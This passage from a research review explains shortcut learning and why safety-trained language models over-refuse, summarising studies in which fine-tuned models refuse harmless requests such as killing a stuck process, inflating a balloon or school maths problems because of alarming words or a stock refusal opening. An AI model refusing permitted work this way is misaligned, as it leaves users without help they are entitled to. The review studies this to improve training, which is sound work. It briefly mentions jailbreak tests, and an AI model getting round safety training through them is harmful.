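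The proof's construction fits the paper's experiment less well. With 100 conflict examples and 298 noise inputs, 4k/d is 1.34, so using the shortcut and the noise takes a larger weight norm than using the perfect input alone. A mixture of all three could have a smaller norm than either, but the construction doesn't show that the shortcut would dominate that mixture. The trained model clearly did rely on the shortcut: it was about 90% accurate on new examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% accurate where it was wrong. Slow training may be part of the reason, and if so, the experiment is closer to gradient starvation than the paper suggests.

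The theorem seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have little bias. The noise inputs probably account for much of the difference. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two features, so a linear network has nothing to memorise the exceptions with. The loss also matters, because with squared error and fewer inputs than examples, the only zero-loss solution in Puli and colleagues' task uses the perfect input alone.

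The slab experiments are harder to reconcile with a tendency towards large margins. A boundary that used all 50 features would lie further from the examples than one that used only the linear feature, but the networks trained by Shah and colleagues learned the latter. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why networks fail to learn more reliable features later. It also can't explain a preference between two linear features, which are equally simple. The two accounts may well describe different situations.

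### Learning speed and the shape of the data

In the linearised theory, learning speeds follow from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel splits into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. With squared error, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so a pattern with twice the eigenvalue takes half as long to learn.

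Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to a linear network and clustered data. Most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut gives the right answer. The patterns that align with these large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

The imbalance lasts after training has converged. Take clusters whose centres are perpendicular to each other and all at distance 1 from the origin. The final weight on a cluster's pattern is then π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the spread of examples around the centres. For clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, the weights depend heavily on the spread:

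| Spread σ² | Weight for the 45% cluster | Weight for the 5% cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that margin-seeking can't be the only cause of shortcut learning, because a strong penalty on large margins leads to the same ratio between the weights as squared error does. But their data differ importantly from those of Puli and colleagues, in which the perfect input gives every example the same margin. Lim and colleagues' clusters are spread out, so no linear rule can do this.

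The weights in the table are also those of the best linear fit to the whole distribution, so they would show almost no bias by Hermann and colleagues' standard. Lim and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that networks use shortcuts than that they overuse them.

### When more data changes the feature

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to specify a rule, which is fixed, plus the number needed to encode the labels given that rule, which grows with every example. A simple, unreliable rule therefore gives the shortest description of a small dataset, while a complex, reliable rule gives the shortest description once the dataset is large enough.

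Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time and the intended feature is always right. Encoding each label takes 0.47 bits on average with the shortcut and none with the intended feature. If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to specify, it gives the shorter total description of the rule and labels once there are more than about 4,300 examples. If the two features agree on every training example, the shortcut gives the shorter description however many examples there are.

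To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, and added colour as an unreliable shortcut. Networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and on the digit's shape when it was large. They varied the reliability and complexity of the features, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched. The switch was more gradual than predicted, because networks near the switching point used both features.

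The match is less surprising than the correlation makes it seem, because the researchers estimated how many bits a rule takes to specify by training networks on that feature alone and adding up the extra error they made before learning it. The theory therefore uses the number of examples a network needs to learn each feature separately to predict which one it will choose when they compete. It does not explain why some features take more examples to learn than others.

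More data can also make a network less robust. In another version of the task, each image carried a watermark that helped predict the label, but to use it the network had to memorise a large set of patterns. As the dataset grew, networks first relied more on the digit's shape, then less as they switched to the watermarks. More data favours the most predictive feature, which may not be the intended one. In refusal data, the most predictive feature could be the writing habits of the people who wrote the harmful prompts.

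### Where the predictions differ

On all of these accounts, a network can rely on a proxy even though it could have learned the intended feature, and reliability alone doesn't determine which feature it uses. If a proxy and the intended feature agree on every training example, the network tends to rely on whichever is easier for it, where "easier" means simpler, larger, faster to learn or shorter to describe, depending on the account.

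They differ on what would happen if a developer changed the training:

| Account | More passes over the same data | More examples with the same mix of conflicts | Squared error instead of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | The intended feature keeps growing, often too slowly to matter | Fresh conflict examples keep teaching the intended feature | No starvation under the formal definition |
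| Maximum margin | Reliance on the proxy remains | Reliance falls once there are too many exceptions to memorise | In the linear task, the model learns the perfect input alone |
| Leading eigenfunctions | Reliance remains after training converges | Reliance remains | Reliance remains |
| Compression | No prediction | The network switches to the more predictive feature | No prediction |

The choice also depends on the network's initial weights. Hermann and Lampinen could predict which feature a network would choose by examining what it represented before training, when its weights were random. A pretrained model begins fine-tuning with far richer representations. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description needed to specify a complex rule, because the weights already contain part of it. If so, a pretrained model should switch to the intended feature after fewer examples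 than a network trained from scratch, provided the intended feature is the more predictive one.

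## Does pretraining stop a language model from choosing the easy cue?

Pretraining makes a language model less likely to rely on an easy cue, but it doesn't prevent this. The theory of gradient starvation describes networks that start from random weights and learn every feature during training. A language model has already been pretrained on a huge amount of text, including text about murder, fraud and operating systems, before safety fine-tuning begins. It probably already represents much of what separates a harmful request from one that only sounds harmful, so fine-tuning may only have to select that feature.

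### Unlearned and unused features

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a stuck process may not represent harm at all, or it may represent harm but give it too little weight in the decision. The feature is unlearned in the first case and unused in the second. BERT represented who followed whom in the sentence about the lawyer and the judge, so that feature was unused. Fixing an unlearned feature requires data rich enough to teach the concept, whereas fixing an unused one may take only a few examples in which the proxy fails.

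Starvation can still affect the choice between features that already exist. In the earlier calculation, the network registered wording three times as strongly as harm, and wording ended up supplying nine tenths of the margin. Suppose pretraining strengthens the harm feature. The weight on a feature grows in proportion to the feature's strength and then multiplies that strength again, so the feature's share of the score depends on the square of its strength. With wording fixed at a strength of 3, the results at a margin of 5 are:

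| Strength of harm | Score from wording | Score from harm | Probability of refusing the stuck process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 87% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 20% |

The fine-tuning data are the same in every row and contain no conflict examples, so nothing in them favours harm over wording. With a strength of 2, the model represents harm twice as well as before but still gives the wrong answer, while with a strength of 4 it gives the right one.

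Real fine-tuning also changes the features themselves. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a simple network reuses its old features or learns new ones depends on the scale of its starting weights. There is a trade-off between the two, but a smaller starting scale in the earlier layers lets the network do some of both. The theory covers linear networks that process each input dimension separately, and the experiments used image networks and small transformers doing modular arithmetic, so the results don't establish how much a large language model would reuse old features or learn new ones.

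### Retraining only the last layer

The best evidence that neglected features survive comes from image classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and the rarest of the four combinations has only 56 images. They mainly measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst.

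A standard network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Another network, trained only on images whose background matched the bird, scored 38.4% on ordinary images but 94% on grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Training with misleading backgrounds had barely damaged the network's ability to recognise birds.

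However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many birds. The result therefore shows that bird features survived fine-tuning, but provides less evidence about whether a network can learn them when the background also predicts the label.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier trained on the network's internal features could still identify the harder picture when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much less well with cars and trucks. When the digit indicated the wrong label in 1% of the training images, the classifier came close to the best possible accuracy on all three kinds of picture. So the networks came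 closest to leaving a feature unlearned when the feature was hard and the proxy was perfect. Starvation should also be strongest in this case, though Kirichenko and colleagues didn't measure the training signal.

Their repair, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. They tested it on two image tasks and two text tasks, using a pretrained BERT for the text.

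| Task | Proxy | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence inference (MultiNLI) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

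The average falls because the proxy helped on the common combinations. A method that trains the whole network with group labels reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same tasks, so also training the earlier layers added little.

Retraining only the last layer doesn't always fully correct a network's reliance on the easy cue. Image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on images without their usual texture raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

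### What this can and cannot show about language models

The two text tasks show that BERT's features could support better answers than BERT gave. The gains were smaller than on the image tasks, and both tasks had only two or three possible labels. A chatbot's last layer produces probabilities for tens of thousands of word pieces, so there is no separate "refuse or answer" layer to replace. The choice to refuse may also be made many layers earlier.

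The repair also depends on balanced data, which include conflict examples. Without such examples, a new last layer can go wrong in the same way as the old one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested this by training new classifiers on top of networks that had learned both an easy feature and a hard one. The classifiers relied on both features equally when neither predicted the label well, but relied much more on the easy one when both did. Safety data in which alarming words and harm nearly always coincide would resemble the second condition.

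Researchers often look for unused features with a linear probe, a classifier like the decoder that Hermann and Lampinen used, but the model may not use the signal the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model, into smaller features and deleted some of them from the model's activity. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the outputs. Deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

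*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives one reason for the mismatch, which is that a probe with no penalty on large weights amplifies faint signals that happen to correlate with the target. In the paper's experiments, a moderate penalty made probes better at finding directions that changed the model's output. A probe for harm could therefore be accurate on a chatbot even if the signal it reads has never influenced a refusal.

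### Fine-tuning can damage features

Hermann and Lampinen found that training suppressed some neglected features, and *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found the same in image networks. It measured the contribution of each block of layers and found that earlier blocks typically did more to encode the proxy, while later blocks accounted for forgetting the intended feature.

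Fine-tuning can also make a language model lose word meanings. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) fine-tuned a model on reviews in which "movie" tended to come with negative labels and "book" with positive ones. Afterwards, the words nearest to "movie" in the model's internal representation included "disappointing" and "fooled". If safety training changed "kill" in the same way, the model would lose some of the information it needs to distinguish killing a process from killing a person.

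Fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour faster than it damages the model's representations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on text that followed only some rules of an artificial grammar, then tested whether they still represented the others. The probe was trained only on the retained rules, so it could succeed on a dropped rule only if the model still represented both in the same way. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed use of the dropped rules, but the representations drifted slowly. A short round of safety training may therefore leave most features in place.

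Changing fewer weights may also limit new reliance on a proxy. In one test in *Belief-Sim* (2026), removing or altering a proxy changed about 11% of a Qwen classifier's predictions after full fine-tuning, but none when only the last layer had been trained. Most of the other comparisons showed little reliance on the proxy after either kind of training, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

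A pretrained model may also have features that developers don't want it to use. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) treat fine-tuning as making the model rely more on a feature it already represents, such as a malicious persona. They try to block this added reliance without deleting the feature, because the model may need it for legitimate work.

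### How pretraining supplies the intended features

A model has to learn the intended features in pretraining before fine-tuning can select them. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, after checking that each model could learn either rule from unambiguous data. The models learned to represent grammatical features fairly early in pretraining, but needed far more pretraining data before they preferred them to surface features.

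Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, study why models learn some features late in training. They use "syntax" for frequent local patterns, such as the equals signs and semicolons in computer code, and "semantics" for longer links, such as the one between a variable and the line that gave it a value. They argue that syntax dominates early training and holds back the learning of semantics.

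Part of their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current one in a transformer. The attention weights add up to 1, and the training signal for a token's attention score is proportional to that token's weight. If a semicolon's score is 5 higher than the right variable's, the variable gets a weight of about 0.007, so its score receives almost no training signal even if the prediction is wrong.

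Zhao and Du call this gradient starvation, but it differs from the effect described earlier, in which the signal fades because the network already gives the right answer. Here, the signal can fade while the loss is still high.

Researchers tested the idea by training a small transformer on artificial code. The gradients on variables stayed low at first, then surged as the model began to learn the semantic links. Learning sped up when the researchers blocked the gradients from syntactic tokens or removed those tokens from the data, and it slowed when they added noise to the variables' gradients. This is fairly strong evidence of competition, because they changed the training signal directly. They also examined saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models. In the 160-million-parameter version, updates to the attention weights began to align steadily with the semantic links only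 after about 20,000 training steps.

Those results all concern pretraining or training from scratch. Zhao and Du also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but only to test a new loss that rewards attention to the right variable. On a task of filling in missing variables in Python, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 0.335 to 0.343, and the new loss raised it to 0.362. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised Llama's score from 0.710 to 0.863. The new loss raised it to 0.896. The new loss could help even if starvation wasn't the problem, so these results don't show that syntax starves semantics during fine-tuning.

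### Ease of extraction and a few exceptions

Lovering and colleagues asked whether a feature's extractability after pretraining predicts its use after fine-tuning. They measured extractability by how quickly and accurately a classifier could learn to detect the feature, starting from the pretrained model. They built 20 datasets for judging whether sentences are grammatical. In one, the intended feature was subject-verb agreement and the proxy was sentence length.

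For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of proxy-only examples the model needed to perform near-perfectly. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the proxy. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the proxy, T5 learned the right rule even though the proxy had never failed in training.

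BERT and T5 scored above 0.99 on every intended feature when they learned it in isolation, so difficulty alone can't explain their failures. The proxy had displaced a feature they could learn. But the paper didn't test whether changing extractability changes the outcome, and it states that it hasn't established a causal relationship. Its measure of extractability also comes from training the whole model on each feature separately, so it reflects both how fast the model learns a feature and what the model already represented. Cruz and colleagues later found a similar relationship when they trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning.

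Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied exceptions to the easy cue in real data in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI, which has 393,000 sentence pairs, and tested them on HANS, which contains sentence pairs in which heavy word overlap is misleading. BERT with random starting weights scored 49.9% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and a large RoBERTa scored 77.1%.

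The apparently general robustness of pretrained models depended on a small number of training examples. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't entail it. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailing pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing. Removing the same number of random examples didn't cause a similar drop.

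Pretraining helped the models generalise from exceptions to the easy cue, but they still needed exceptions to learn from. The linear model of Puli and colleagues was also trained on exceptions, but it memorised their noise. BERT probably did better because it already represented sentence structure, so using that structure was an easier way to fit the exceptions than memorising each one.

BERT was slow to learn from the exceptions. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on the exceptions took more than 15 passes to approach zero. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned from the exceptions.

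Exceptions in the training data weren't enough on a harder task, in which Tu and colleagues trained models to recognise questions with the same meaning. The dataset had 247 exceptions, which were pairs that contained the same words but differed in meaning. On a test made of such pairs, pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, about the same as BERT with random weights (41%). Even with nearly 12,000 training examples drawn from that kind of test, the pretrained models struggled to reach 90%, whereas they quickly reached 100% when trained on HANS examples. The number of exceptions a model needs depends on how subtle the difference is, and harm is much more varied than the word order in HANS.

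### Supervised and preference-based fine-tuning

Most of these language experiments trained classifiers, but *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Scale AI, compared methods that developers use for chatbots. These were SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs of replies. The models were Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

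The tasks were mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document. The researchers set the spurious correlation in the training data at 10% or 90%. In some conditions, a second feature could explain the correct replies, and in others the training examples covered only a narrow part of the task.

Accuracy was often, but not always, lower at the 90% level than at the 10% level. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while SFT did better on questions about documents. On an instruction task labelled "tiny constraints", the three models' average accuracy with DPO fell from 40.1% at the 10% level to 37.1% at the 90% level. At 90%, they averaged 39.9% with KTO and 32.9% with SFT.

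SFT's advantage on documents probably has little to do with robustness, because it already outperformed DPO and KTO there when the correlation was only 10%. Some other conditions were too hard to show differences between the methods. In one instruction task, SFT scored zero with every model at both correlation levels, and DPO's average of 11.9% at the 10% level came almost entirely from the smallest model.

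The methods also used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, which may explain some of the differences in their results. The study had no condition without any spurious correlation, so it's hard to say how much of the intended behaviour the cue displaced. The results support the modest conclusion that neither supervised nor preference-based training is reliably safer. The study didn't measure the training signal, so we can't tell whether gradient starvation was responsible.

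### Competing cues in newer experiments

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which of two rules Llama 3.1 8B followed after training on examples that fitted both. Each of the 200 examples gave two numbers and an answer, which was always both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. The test used numbers for which the rules disagreed, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

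After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave the first rule's answer in 65.3% of cases and the second rule's in the other 34.7%, so it always computed one of the two correctly. With an extra training term built from a written description of the intended rule, it followed whichever rule was intended in at least 96% of cases. Both rules were therefore well within its ability. Its preference for the first is harder to interpret, because the first number was in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, and one rule involved addition and the other subtraction.

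Another of their experiments tested a more realistic shortcut. The model had to choose among five diagnoses for an invented patient, and some training cases included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. The model diagnosed 65.8% of test cases correctly when there was no suggestion, but only 37.0% when the researchers added a misleading one to the same clinical evidence. Its accuracy without a suggestion shows that it could use much of the evidence. But the pretrained model may already have tended to defer to suggestions, so the drop doesn't show that fine-tuning created the reliance on them.

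*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a video question-answering model before and after fine-tuning. The shortcut is to guess the answer from the text of the question and the options. On one benchmark, fine-tuning widened the gap between the model's accuracy with the video and its accuracy from the text alone. The model therefore gained more from the video than before, even though it had also learned the shortcut.

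On another benchmark, Perception Test, text-only accuracy rose by 17.0 percentage points while accuracy with the video did not change. The paper concludes that the shortcut had displaced much of what the model drew from the video. That is reasonable, but the model might instead have become able to answer the same questions from either the text alone or the video. Questions whose text suggests one answer and whose video shows another would distinguish these explanations.

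## Do models trained to refuse learn wording instead of harm?

Models trained to refuse rely on a request's wording, but they also respond to harm to some extent. The balance depends heavily on how the refusals in the training data are worded and which harmless requests accompany them. Most of the evidence comes from over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because researchers can easily write many conflict examples like the request about the stuck process.

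### The stock sentence and the reason

A typical refusal in safety data opens with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim tested what a model learns from each part. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and no earlier training as chatbots. Each training set had 1,024 general instructions with ordinary answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. The harmful requests were the same in every set, but a larger model rewrote the refusals to contain only the stock sentence, only the reason, or both.

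In two further conditions, the reply contained only a reason. The reason was request-specific in one condition, naming the action (for example, by stating that counterfeiting money is illegal), and generic in the other, referring only to "this kind of behavior".

Kim and Kim then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from two test sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and with harmless lookalikes from XSTest and a similar set called OKTest. The compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B were:

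| Refusals in the training data | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Request-specific reason only | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Generic reason only | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |

Removing the stock sentence raised one model's compliance on XSTest from 39% to 71%, and the other three models gained between 24 and 28 percentage points. Compliance with harmful requests sometimes rose slightly. The largest rise was for Mistral with request-specific reasons, from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct and from 1% to 6% on AdvBench. Some of these rises may result from how the language model used as a judge classified the replies. When GPT-5.1 judged them instead, Llama's rate on MaliciousInstruct after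 training on reasons alone was 2%, not 6%.

Kim and Kim also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Llama complied with 20% of them on average after training on reasons alone, 21% after training on both parts, and 25% after training on the stock sentence alone. Dropping the stock sentence therefore didn't make Llama easier to jailbreak in these tests.

The reasons were about four times as long as the stock sentences, so length could have explained the difference. To check, Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, which made the replies almost as short as the stock sentences. Llama still complied with 74% of the XSTest requests. The pattern also held in larger models. Compliance in Llama-3.1-70B rose from 50% with both parts to 75% with reasons alone.

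Adding more safety data made Llama refuse more XSTest prompts when it was trained on the stock sentence alone. Its compliance fell from 48% with 256 harmful requests to 16% with 2,048, but stayed at about 70% when it was trained on reasons alone. Compliance with harmful requests was already 3% or less with 256 examples, so the extra refusals could add little safety. In the larger set, refusals also outnumbered general instructions by two to one, which might push any model towards refusing, but the models trained on reasons alone had the same imbalance and hardly changed.

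### How the scoring affects the result

The judge applied different standards to harmful and harmless requests. It counted any attempt to supply the information in a harmful request as compliance, even after an apology. If the request was harmless, it counted any apology, disclaimer or ethical warning as a refusal, even if a full answer followed. In Kim and Kim's example, a model asked how to shoot a goal in football apologised for having no physical abilities, then offered tips on shooting.

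This probably exaggerates the effect of the stock sentence, because a model trained to write "I'm sorry, but" will sometimes write it before a helpful answer. Human raters found a compliance rate of 74% on XSTest, close to the strict judge's 71%, but they rated only replies from a model trained on reasons alone, which was unlikely to open with an apology. In one published example, a model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, so the stock sentence very likely does increase real refusals, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

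These experiments also don't measure how commercial chatbots behave. The released chat version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of the XSTest requests and 7% of the AdvBench requests, so it over-refused less than any of the Llama models in the table. Its developer hasn't published the training data, so we can't tell which part of the training caused the difference.

### Why a fixed opening matters

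Moving the stock sentence from the beginning of the reply to the middle raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 39% to 58%, and moving it to the end raised compliance to 60%, even though the rest of the reply stayed almost the same. This is probably because a model writes its reply one token at a time. If refusals open with the stock sentence, the model has to choose between refusing and answering before it has written anything about the request. This fits a wider tendency for safety training to act mainly on a reply's opening words.

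The opening can lower compliance without expressing a refusal. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, and compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%. Only the replies to harmful requests began this way, so the phrase distinguished the safety data from the rest. When someone asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model thanked them, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber.

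A fixed opening makes safety training similar to the two-label task from the first section. The model has to predict whether a request gets the opening, and alarming words are enough to predict this in the training data. But to predict the words of a request-specific reason well, the model has to represent what is wrong with that request. This would explain why request-specific reasons worked better than generic ones.

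Varying the refusal sentence, which should help if repetition is the problem, is at best a partial fix. Kim and Kim wrote 15 versions of it, and Llama's compliance on XSTest rose from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for reasons alone, while Gemma's stayed at 44%. The gain is probably limited because every version still announces the refusal at the start.

### Tying refusal to a single word

The most direct evidence that models use wording comes from an experiment with five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Kim and Kim trained five versions of each model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, the stock sentence appeared only in replies to requests containing one chosen word, which were about 51 of the 256. All the other refusals gave only a reason. The test used 50 harmless requests for each word. Llama's compliance rates were:

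| Word in the harmless request | Stock sentence tied to this word | Stock sentence tied to another word (average) | No stock sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| kill | 76% | 82.5% | 82% |
| money | 36% | 42% | 60% |
| steal | 52% | 65.5% | 64% |
| shoot | 72% | 88.5% | 88% |

Tying the stock sentence to a word lowered compliance with harmless requests containing that word by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with tying it to another word. The harmful requests were identical in every version, so the drop must come from the link between the word and the sentence. Some individual differences are small, since a difference of 6 points represents only three requests. The training also had a more general effect. Compliance with requests about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the sentence was tied to a different word, whichever word that was.

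A word made refusal more likely, but other information in the request still affected the decision. Even when the stock sentence was tied to "kill", Llama answered about three quarters of the harmless requests that contained the word.

Kim and Kim also tested which words in a request affected the start of the reply, by blanking out one word at a time and measuring the change in the model's uncertainty about its first token. For 79 XSTest requests, they then checked by hand whether the influential words were relevant to the request's meaning. After training on reasons alone, the words were relevant in 78 requests. After training on both parts, they were relevant in only 7. In 48 others they were risky words such as "kill", and in the remaining 24 they were irrelevant.

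The first token of a reply usually shows whether a model trained on the stock sentence is refusing. It shows less about the decision of a model trained on reasons alone, which can begin a refusal and a helpful answer in similar ways. The results therefore don't directly compare how the two models decide whether to refuse.

### Harmless parts of harmful requests

Harmful requests contain other proxies besides alarming words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the harmless ones "refusal triggers". Their example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video. The request also contains the phrase "can you help me" and the idea of making a video, and safety training pairs both with a refusal.

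To isolate the triggers, they had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm but keep everything else. They accepted a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. GPT-4o then produced three increasingly loose paraphrases of each rewrite.

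They tested these requests on a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to stop it refusing. One copy was fine-tuned on refusals alone, and another on refusals mixed with general instructions and helpful answers. The refusal rates were:

| Harmless test request | Before training | After refusals alone | After refusals and general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of a harmful request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
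| Paraphrase with the same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Paraphrase that may drop one detail | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Paraphrase that may drop many details | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The 100% in the middle column is weak evidence for triggers, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its data by refusing everything. The last column is more informative because that model was also trained on many helpful answers. It still refused 71% of the harmless rewrites, and the rate fell to 45% as the requests became less like the harmful ones.

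Another result suggests a different cue. In the main comparison, Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 general examples, and the trained model refused 95.8% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test, up from none before training. It also refused 99.1% of a set of database questions. They suggest that database terms such as "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous, but this can't explain the refusal of school maths. The model may have learned to answer only requests that resembled its general examples and to refuse everything else, which would also be reliance on surface features, but not on the triggers taken from harmful requests.

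### Replacing 22,000 examples with 248

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues paired the harmless rewrites with helpful answers and used these pairs, only 248 in total, in place of the general data. They are conflict examples because they keep the topic and phrasing of a harmful request but call for an answer.

| Test | Before training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
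| Refused: ordinary requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: harmless lookalikes (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refused: maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: hard lookalikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Complied: harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Complied: harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 80% | 0% | 3% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. It rose more, from 8.2% to 25.3%, when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The fine-tuned model also still refused more than half of the hard lookalikes.

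The less closely the examples matched the harmful requests, the more often the model refused ordinary ones. Replacing the original rewrites with the second level of paraphrase raised refusals of ordinary requests from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with the general data. The loosest paraphrases gave 60.3%. Tu and colleagues found something similar in sentence inference, where a few exceptions to the easy cue mattered far more than the size of the dataset.

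These figures come from a crude count of refusals. Xue and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would miss a refusal that only explained why something was illegal, and would count a helpful answer as a refusal if it began with an apology. The same search would count many refusals from the models Kim and Kim trained on reasons alone as compliance. Some of the apparent loss of safety could therefore be a change in how the model declines, and some refusals of harmless requests could have gone uncounted.

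Classifiers that check whether a chatbot's replies are harmful can learn from similarly lopsided data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets used to train such classifiers. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on these datasets relied on refusal language as a sign that a reply was harmless.

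### Does the model still represent harm?

A model that wrongly refuses a request may represent the request as harmful, or represent it as harmless and refuse anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in Llama and Qwen chat models.

They recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers. At the first point, requests grouped by whether they were harmful. Harmless requests that the model went on to refuse tended to lie closer to other harmless requests than to harmful ones. At the second point, requests grouped by whether the model refused them, so the same wrongly refused requests lay closer to the harmful requests that the model refused.

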